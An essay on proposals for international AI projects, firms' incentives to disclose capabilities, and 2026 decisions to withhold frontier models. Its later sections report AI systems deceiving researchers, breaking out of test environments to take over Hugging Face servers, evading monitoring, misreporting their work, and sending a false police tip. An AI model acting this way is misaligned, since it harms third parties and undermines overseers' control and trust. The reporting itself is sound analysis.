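A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had not attacked a member or attempted a large training run without permission. Such a country could trade in AI products and buy access to the models the project chose to offer. It would also receive a share of the reserved 10% and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would get none of this, and members would cut them off from AI-related trade.

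Half of the reserved 10% would be divided equally among countries and the other half by population. If the project paid out $1 trillion in a year to 190 eligible countries, each country would get about $263 million, plus about $6 for each inhabitant. This would be about $269 per person in a country of one million people, but a little over $6 per person in India. The American stake would yield about $1,500 per American, although the United States would have paid for it. For most of the world's people, access to the AI would probably be worth more than the dividend.

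The members could withdraw these benefits, since they would decide who was in good standing. Outsiders would also have as much reason to doubt the promise about sovereignty as they have to doubt the American pledges that Patell and Guest examine.

### An allied partnership run from Washington

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions for governing AI. The first three are national regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries that don't regulate their developers. The fourth is a partnership in which the US government, its democratic allies and leading companies would build frontier AI together.

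Belfield mainly compares an AI partnership with the F-35 fighter jet programme. The countries that helped develop the jet fell into three tiers, which determined how much technology they received, which subcontracts their companies could bid for, and how early they got the aircraft. An AI partnership would probably favour the United States in the same way. Belfield expects the US government to inform and consult its allies but make the decisions itself, because it would not risk being outvoted.

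| | MacAskill's project (Forethought) | Allied partnership (Belfield) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Investors, in proportion to their stakes; 10% reserved for countries in good standing | Companies profit; allies negotiate their share before joining |
| Model access | Members, and paying countries in good standing | The United States first and most; allies have limited access |
| Technical knowledge | The project owns it; passing it to companies is a major decision | Could depend on a partner's tier, as with the F-35 |
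| A say | Votes tied to equity, with extra consent for major decisions | Consultation, and the freedom to leave |
| What stays secret | Weights, which no founder can unlock alone | Weights and methods, under American security rules |

Under Belfield's proposal, allies would have no vote, but they could withhold things the United States needs, such as Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chips. Belfield therefore argues that Washington would have to act in ways most of them could accept. Their leverage would be strongest at the beginning, because once the project had its chips and a powerful model, an ally that left would lose its access and might do the project little damage.

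Belfield ranks the allied partnership above both private companies and a purely American project on legitimacy, safety and peacefulness. It ranks second to the American project on security, and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and Belfield says the field has reached no consensus.

### CERN for AI, open or closed

People often call projects like these a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. The comparison works for cost, since particle accelerators also became too expensive for small countries to build alone. But Belfield thinks it fails for security, because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics. CERN publishes its results. An AI laboratory that published its weights and methods would spread knowledge widely but give away its lead.

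Belfield also considers a joint project without the United States. It could combine chip-making in the Netherlands and East Asia with British and Canadian researchers and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, in a programme inspired by CERN that might have become the core of such a project. Belfield considers this a second-best option, useful mainly as a threat to make Washington include its allies properly. Even the threat's credibility is doubtful, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence.

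In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a closed laboratory called the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, who could still develop AI for narrow purposes. The members would fund and oversee it together and share the benefits equitably, but the dangerous models and the knowledge of how to build them would stay inside a highly secure facility. "Equitably" is much vaguer than MacAskill's percentages, and the proposal does not address whether a worldwide moratorium is politically feasible.

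### Whether a coalition would hold back

A coalition that absorbed the leading companies would end the race among them and might gain a long enough lead to pause. Forethought argues that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be "hugely valuable" while AI is rapidly improving itself.

Requiring several governments to agree can also prevent mistakes. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each founder has a 30% chance of wrongly judging it safe. A government acting alone would deploy it 30% of the time. If deployment needed the United States and at least five of the other eight founders, and all nine judged independently, the chance would fall below 2%. But the same rule would block a safe model 44% of the time if each founder had a 30% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If all nine governments relied on the same flawed test, most of the protection against deploying a dangerous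 model would disappear.

MacAskill's draft applies this brake to deployment but not clearly to research. His list of major decisions does not include starting a training run, and he doesn't say whether using a model internally counts as deploying it. A safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes might cover both. If it didn't, the United States could use its simple majority to approve a training run or internal use, and to refuse a pause that every other member wanted. The other members' only recourse would then be their kill switches, which would be a drastic response to a disagreement over a test result.

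Rivals outside the coalition would push it to hurry. Forethought acknowledges that a group of democracies is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. The larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill would gladly accept in exchange for more control over the final stages. Member governments would also have a financial motive to hurry, since they earn no profits from a model while it is delayed.

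More members also means more people who could leak or steal the technology. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, though several of the others were American. Belfield would reduce the risk by putting the partnership's data centres in the United States under American guard, but this would deny the other founders the physical control MacAskill wants them to have. MacAskill's project would make an American takeover harder but would have more sites to defend.

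A coalition would find it hard to conceal that it had a powerful AI. Belfield expects public debate in several countries over such an expensive project, and thinks it would be difficult to secretly persuade allies and companies to support a surprise attack. The coalition could also show rivals redacted safety tests to reassure them. It could be open in these ways and still keep its weights and methods strictly secret.

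MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote about it. He now thinks it more likely that using AI to do AI research will speed up progress relatively little, and that companies will solve alignment for commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for giving one project a monopoly.

### What existing groupings commit to

Two groups from 2025 and 2026 come closest to a coalition on advanced AI, but neither owns a frontier model or has agreed to build one.

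Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The declaration remained open to others. A version published the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

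The declaration's signatories agreed to develop a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This is the most useful promise for judging how a company would handle a lead, because it covers models that the public can't see. But the declaration sets no deadlines and no common risk threshold at which developers must shut a model down. It also has no formula for sharing profits, model access or control.

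Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, covers the supplies needed for AI, including minerals, energy and chips. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories at the start and 25 by August 2026. The first seven included five of MacAskill's nine proposed founders: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia. According to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*, members intend to pursue joint ventures and investments and to keep sensitive technology away from "countries of concern". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the initiative aims to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, which would let Washington share access while keeping most of the control.

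Pax Silica gives members little reason to slow down. Under the initiative, 35 countries have signed a separate declaration that favours growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers the initiative worthwhile but notes criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

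Ten members, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they proposed five working groups, on subjects such as AI adoption and technology security, but did not settle how to carry out their commitments. The US State Department has said it intends to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, a thousandth of what Belfield's partnership might need. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that money the department had spent.

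## Pressures on firms to reveal what their AI can do

Investors, customers and recruits want to know how good a company's AI is before they commit their money or careers to it. A company with a lead has the most to gain by showing them, but whatever it shows also reaches its rivals. Economists have studied this conflict since the early 1980s, and their models help explain which facts AI companies publish.

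### Why silence looks like weakness

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981. Suppose three AI companies each have an unreleased model. If investors knew how good the models were, they would value the company with the best one at $120 billion, the second at $50 billion and the third at $10 billion. Because they don't know, they value each at the average, $60 billion. A company can prove how good its model is or stay silent, but it can't lie.

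The best company offers proof, which doubles its valuation. Investors then know that the two silent companies are the weaker ones, and value each at $30 billion. The middling company benefited from silence when investors valued it at $60 billion, but now it gains $20 billion by offering proof too. Only the weakest company then stays silent, and investors value it at $10 billion. Economists call this unravelling.

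Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling can stop partway if disclosure is costly, for instance because it helps competitors. Suppose disclosure costs a company $50 billion in future profits. The best company still discloses, because it would be worth $70 billion after disclosing but only $60 billion if it stayed silent. The middling company would be worth nothing after disclosing, so it stays silent even if investors mistake it for the weakest. If disclosure cost $100 billion, the best company would stay silent too, because disclosing would leave it worth only $20 billion.

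Some disclosures help a company's rivals more than others. Rivals can learn little from a test score about how to match it, while a training method might let them catch up completely. A company should therefore be much more eager to publish its scores than its methods.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* also covers a model by Ronald Dye in which outsiders don't know whether a company has any information to disclose. A company with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test. The model applies well to AI because outsiders seldom know what a developer has measured internally.

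### What investors reward

Revenue is the evidence of capability that investors can most easily check. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes Anthropic's rise past $65 billion in annualised revenue by August to coding and agentic work (long tasks that an AI carries out with little supervision). Peterson put the figure for May at a little over $47 billion, so sales grew by more than a third in about three months. Anthropic's record share sale followed in November.

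Investors can't learn much about the next model from current revenue, though, and most of the value they are paying for lies years ahead. A striking result from an unreleased model gives them some evidence that growth will continue. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference that the company's enterprise revenue had grown 32% from June to July. The same day, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The timing may be a coincidence, but both announcements gave investors reasons to expect growth.

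Safe Superintelligence shows that investors will sometimes pay without seeing a product. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024 to build superintelligence and sell nothing until it had done so. By April 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion, most recently at a valuation of $32 billion. Its investors relied largely on Sutskever's reputation, earned through published research and visible products elsewhere. The $3 billion is also small by the standards of the largest developers. By Peterson's figures, Anthropic's fixed infrastructure commitments would use it up in less than a month.

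### OpenAI's postponed share sale

In an interview on 11 September 2026, Sam Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year. Because of everything happening with safety, he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He wanted the company to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. He said he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

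OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. The New York Times reported in June that the company was leaning towards a 2027 listing, and that a top consideration was how SpaceX's newly listed shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. Ma adds that markets were volatile in June and still volatile in September, when the war with Iran was pushing up oil prices and inflation forecasts. OpenAI was already considering a delay in June, so Altman's safety concerns in September can't fully explain the decision to wait, though they may have decided it.

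Altman's decision delayed a share sale, not a model. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT for banks, running on its new GPT-6 Astra model, the day before the interview. The decision also meant that OpenAI didn't have to publish a prospectus. The public can read Anthropic's account of its risks but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI filed for its listing confidentially in June.

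### What customers need to see

A customer needs to know whether a model can do a particular job, how often it fails and what it costs. Standard tests allow a rough comparison between suppliers, but a trial on the customer's own work is better. Either way, the supplier has to make the model available, or at least show it to the customer.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch page for its November 2026 models, follows these priorities, presenting professional documents, computer use, coding and efficiency before cybersecurity and safety. Competition makes evidence of capability more important. Cloutier and colleagues consider open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar, so a company that charges more has to show what customers get for the extra money.

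Large contracts can also reward release. The US War Department wants new models within 30 days of their public release, and the 30 days begin only when a company puts a model on sale.

Customers also want to know what happens to their data, and companies can be less forthcoming about that. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on equations of fluid motion, and put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. After learning that OpenAI was working on a related problem, he asked whether it had trained its model on those sessions. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes him saying he got no answer. In its announcement, OpenAI denied accessing any specific user's data to solve the problem, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped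 improve its models.

Few customers need to know how a company trained its model, how much the model speeds up the company's own research, or whether the company has a better model that they can't buy yet. Announcing the better model early may even reduce sales, if some customers decide to wait for it.

### Scientists who want to publish

Researchers build their reputations by publishing, so a secretive employer may have to pay them more. Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He studied biologists who were finishing postdoctoral positions and had several job offers, and compared the offers each person received. Comparing salaries across different people would have been misleading, because companies that allow publication may also hire better scientists, who earn more everywhere. Offers that allowed more scientific freedom, including the right to publish,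 came with salaries roughly a fifth to a quarter lower.

If AI researchers felt the same way, someone who would accept $1 million a year at an open laboratory would want about $1.25 million to $1.33 million at a secretive one. For a thousand such people, secrecy would cost a company $250 million to $330 million a year. That is much less than the $2 billion a month that the hypothetical company in the earlier example lost by withholding its newest model. The comparison is rough, since AI researchers may care less about journals than biologists do, or may value secrecy because they own shares. But it suggests that researchers put less pressure on a company to be open than customers do.

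AI companies' conduct fits this estimate. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from its March 2023 technical report, and gave competition as one reason. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some researchers resented the new rules, but both companies remained among the leading developers.

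A company can meet some of the demand for scientific credit by publishing its model's results, without revealing how it trained the model. But rivalry between companies can limit who gets credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to let him write a paper about its fluid-motion result but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

### Mathematics as an advertisement

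To prove how good an unreleased model is, a company must show outsiders something they can check without using the model. Mathematical proofs are nearly ideal for this. A program called Lean can check each line of a proof written in its language, and the proof reveals almost nothing about how the model that found it was trained.

OpenAI was already revealing what its internal models could do in February 2026, when it ran one on ten research-level problems and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions*. In May, an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. Some mathematicians objected to how the company presented those ten results, and Howlett's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts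 say* reported their accusations.

#### The Navier–Stokes problem

The September result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's system proved that a smooth external force can make the speed of an initially still fluid grow without limit in a finite time. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million reward each. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

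Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI therefore spent more than the prize was worth, and it did not intend to claim it. Its stated goal was to report on the progress of its models and tell the world what to expect from the next ones. That information is useful to the public and equally useful to potential investors in OpenAI.

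The episode also illustrates Verrecchia's cost of disclosure. OpenAI began the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. It later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The rumours were garbled and gave no details of the method, but they helped persuade OpenAI, a competitor, to commit thousands of agents. OpenAI also cites its new model's sudden improvement as a reason.

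#### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, but the public could not use the model that had produced the papers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls it an "internal frontier model" that the company was still working to release responsibly, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, also describes it as unreleased. The announcement doesn't give the model a product name, so it doesn't show whether the model was GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale the following month.

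*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. The papers fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. 42% came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The model attempted about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million. This estimate excludes a major result on the Riemann hypothesis, for which OpenAI used a different procedure. Even so, the exercise was very cheap publicity for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

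OpenAI revealed much less about how the model worked. It published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure, the architecture, the training or the failure rate, and so couldn't judge whether the model's ability would extend beyond mathematics. He was too harsh about the failure rate, since OpenAI did publish figures on attempts. His other complaints are fair, and they concern the facts that would most help a competitor.

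OpenAI had consulted a group of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to release its results, and it followed some of their advice, such as publishing quickly. But the group's first request was that companies stop testing difficult mathematical problems on proprietary models, according to Сизов (2026), in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI continued, and on 26 October it published more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long some computing problems must take to solve. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that this too came from an internal system.

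#### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic advertises unreleased models in the same way. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. In August an unreleased Claude model raised the proportion proven to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, according to *OpenAI 宣布用 AI 模型 88 小时攻克了千禧年大奖难题* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's October release took another approach, ruling out zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. In November Anthropic presented the full proof, again from an unreleased model. The sequence looks much like unravelling, with each company's result making it harder for its rival to stay silent, though the two groups of researchers may just have been working on the same famous problem.

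### How far ahead the internal models are

The clearest published measurement of the gap between OpenAI's internal model and GPT-6 Astra comes from the company's Navier–Stokes announcement. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) reports that the internal model solved up to about 48% of a selected set of open mathematical problems, nearly three times Astra's best result. OpenAI chose the problems and the subject, so the gap may be smaller in the work customers pay for. The October release shows how much the choice of problems matters, since the model produced publishable results on only about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted there and fully solved about 6%.

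Part of the apparent gap between an unreleased model and public ones can come from differences in how hard people have tried to solve problems with them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a commentator who pointed out that two public models, Sol and Fable, had since proved one of the ten August results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Nobody had thought to ask them before. People also try harder once they know a problem is solvable, so the later proofs don't show that the public models were equal to Astra.

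The gap in time is easier to bound. OpenAI advertised the mathematical results of Astra, then unreleased, at the start of August. By 10 September, less than six weeks later, it was selling a product that used the model. Astra's successor solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September. The October announcement links OpenAI's internal model to that result, and the company had still not released that model on 6 October, a month later. OpenAI had these abilities to itself for at least this long in each case, because a company can use a model for some time before announcing anything.

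Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Like Raschka's 93 days, this figure leaves out internal models, so the full lead may be a month or two longer.

### What stays hidden

The need to attract investors, customers and recruits gives firms a reason to reveal their AI's most impressive abilities. Announcing that it has proved a theorem or earned a high test score impresses all three groups and gives away little of the firm's lead. A firm that needed to raise money would therefore find it hard to hide a large lead for long. It could still conceal the size of the lead, since it chooses which results to publish and when.

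Firms keep their training methods hidden because the methods are worth most to rivals and few customers would pay more to see them. Firms have reasons both to reveal and to hide how much AI speeds up their research. Investors would like to know because it affects the next model, but the supporting evidence could help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting most of METR's evidence.

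A company trying only to attract customers would probably not volunteer its model's failures, but California law requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra discloses that the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better at evading monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praises OpenAI for stating some of its bad news plainly. Such reports appear when a model goes on sale. The Astra report calls it the first model OpenAI has deployed *externally* at its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an earlier internal model had reached that threshold.

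Outside inspectors can uncover some of what firms don't reveal under market pressure. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot that places assessors from METR and three other organisations inside the company, with rules on what they may publish and when. But OpenAI grants this access voluntarily and could narrow it later.

A security state is under much less pressure than a firm to reveal what its AI can do. It doesn't need investors or customers, and it can make secrecy a condition of employment, though Stern's result suggests that it might have to pay scientists more or appeal to their patriotism. It may still want to display some of its power to deter enemies. The pressure on a firm could also ease if its lead became so profitable that it could pay for its own research, since it would then have little need to impress investors.

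## When firms released or held back their strongest models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

When Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Reddit users brought up GPT-2 again and asked whether the fuss was hype or marketing (InfoQ, 2026). Google and OpenAI also held back models that year, and the same question applies to them.

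### Anthropic restricts Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model first became public in late March, when a misconfigured publishing system exposed internal documents that described it as a step change in performance, according to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model but did not release it, saying Mythos was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), the developer Simon Willison judged the restriction necessary.

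Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial guide, counts 12 founding organisations and roughly 40 operators of critical infrastructure. The founders included Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and Google. Anthropic would probably not have given access to Google, one of its closest rivals, if its only aim had been to widen its lead.

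Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and the model was still restricted at the start of October. But by June Anthropic had released a closely related model, Claude Fable, to the public. Another unofficial page, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, says that Fable 5.1, on sale since 1 September, is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. Fable refuses high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to Anthropic's Opus models. So Anthropic kept the whole model from the public for at most about 12 weeks, and its most dangerous uses for much longer.

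The visible cost of holding back Mythos Preview was small. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*. At its May revenue rate, Anthropic took in that much in less than a day. It lost more in sales before Fable came out, though outsiders can't calculate how much. Those sales might have been modest, because Anthropic charged its partners five times the price of Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1 costs 60% less than Mythos Preview did, so Anthropic may have spent part of the delay making the model cheap enough to sell.

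The announcement alarmed people who could not use the model. Rival labs formed a coalition to share intelligence, and senior US officials called emergency meetings with technology and banking executives. Companies also began competing to offer restricted access. In July Google gave selected defenders its own cybersecurity model, which CNBC saw as a way to narrow Anthropic's lead, according to Quartz (2026).

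### Google's 13 days

On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but limited its initial release to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep the model away from hackers. It also gave the US government early access. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on 13 October.

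Google intended the restriction to be temporary. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, described the model on the first day as "rolling out soon". Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported that paying subscribers would get access first, after further testing.

A much longer delay had come earlier. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised a major model for June, but Google dropped it. Geo News' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that in the meantime several leaders of the Gemini model left and Google overhauled its AI lab. Mills attributes the delay partly to poor morale. Bloomberg reported that some employees found Argon disappointing in internal tests, which Google denied. Mills also suggests that people might judge the delay less harshly because of the debate over AI safety. An outsider who saw only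 the gap between Google's models could easily have thought Google was being careful when the project was struggling.

Google probably gave up more revenue by discounting the model to attract customers than by restricting it to protect the public. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), developers paid half the normal price until 30 November. If use had stayed constant, the 49 days at half price would have lost Google as much revenue as about 24 days without sales, which is nearly twice as long as the restriction lasted. The comparison is rough because the discount was meant to increase use.

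Google says its Fairwind Program gives defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services early access so that they can build better defences before new threats arrive. Thirteen days is not long for a hospital to find and repair flaws in its software, so preventing misuse depended mostly on the safeguards in the public version.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI postponed GPT-6 Astra and paused some other work while it reviewed its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It launched GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People expected the newer model to be much better at working without human help.

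On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) quotes a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In internal tests it had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Customers kept using GPT-6 Astra and waited perhaps a month longer than planned for an upgrade, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI lost the extra sales from that month and whatever it had spent preparing the abandoned version. Investors did not seem to mind. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared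 with $852 billion in March.

Marketing is an unlikely motive for OpenAI, because its admission, unlike Anthropic's warning that Mythos was too good at finding flaws, did not make its model look good. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so a company that cared only about customers might have made the same decision.

GPT-6.2 Astra's safety report shows that it had such problems too. OpenAI judged Astra's faults tolerable but not the cancelled model's, and outsiders can't tell how close either decision was.

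### Warnings that OpenAI did not act on

The day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried part of the Times article.

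OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied to the Times that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He said that it had slowed some development and needed to improve its safety work faster. The reply appears in 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the article. The Times saw the emails, so the exchange is well documented, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' accounts. If they are right, OpenAI deployed recklessly by continuing to run models internally after they had warned that nobody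 was watching the models properly.

Commercial deadlines don't explain every break-out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported similar disclosures from Anthropic and Meta, and from British government researchers, who had no product to launch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic, blamed OpenAI's weak safeguards and careless training but thought the other companies were not much better.

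#### Anthropic's October account

On 9 October, Anthropic also admitted in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July one of the smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

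Anthropic considered the overall impact of the incidents minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension made its tests less realistic and gave it little to advertise, so it is better evidence of restraint than a delayed launch would be. But Anthropic acted only after the incidents, and it had let Claude use the live internet without monitoring that could promptly catch a false police tip.

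#### Three dismissals

OpenAI announced the same day that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

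Korbak's account is the most specific. OpenAI reportedly told Korbak that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

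Both accounts could be partly true. A company that invites evaluators inside still has secrets to protect, and an employee might break a reasonable rule while raising a legitimate concern. Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the punishment fitted the breach. Whoever was right, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator may tell evaluators less, even though OpenAI began placing METR's assessors inside the company the following month.

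### Why followers publish their weights

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. The best open-weight models come from companies that are behind them, including the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Whether a company is ahead or behind explains much of the difference.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the same model and charge less for access. If this cost the developer three quarters of its sales of access, a leader selling $4 billion a month would lose $3 billion, and a follower selling $40 million would lose $30 million. The follower might recover its loss because outside programmers improve the model and build products around it. Foreign companies that would never send their data to China can run a Chinese model on their own computers, which helps a developer that is short of chips, because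 it doesn't have to run the model for them. A free model three months behind the leader's also limits what the leader can charge.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed would delay competitors only briefly, and that publishing earned respect and helped attract talent. He also said DeepSeek would not switch to closed models.

Other developers have become more guarded about releasing their models as their ambitions or abilities grew. Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that Meta could publish its models because its business did not depend on selling access to them. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but sold Qwen3-Max, its largest model when it appeared in 2025,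 only as a service. Leading firms do publish weaker models. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, and Google publishes its small Gemma models.

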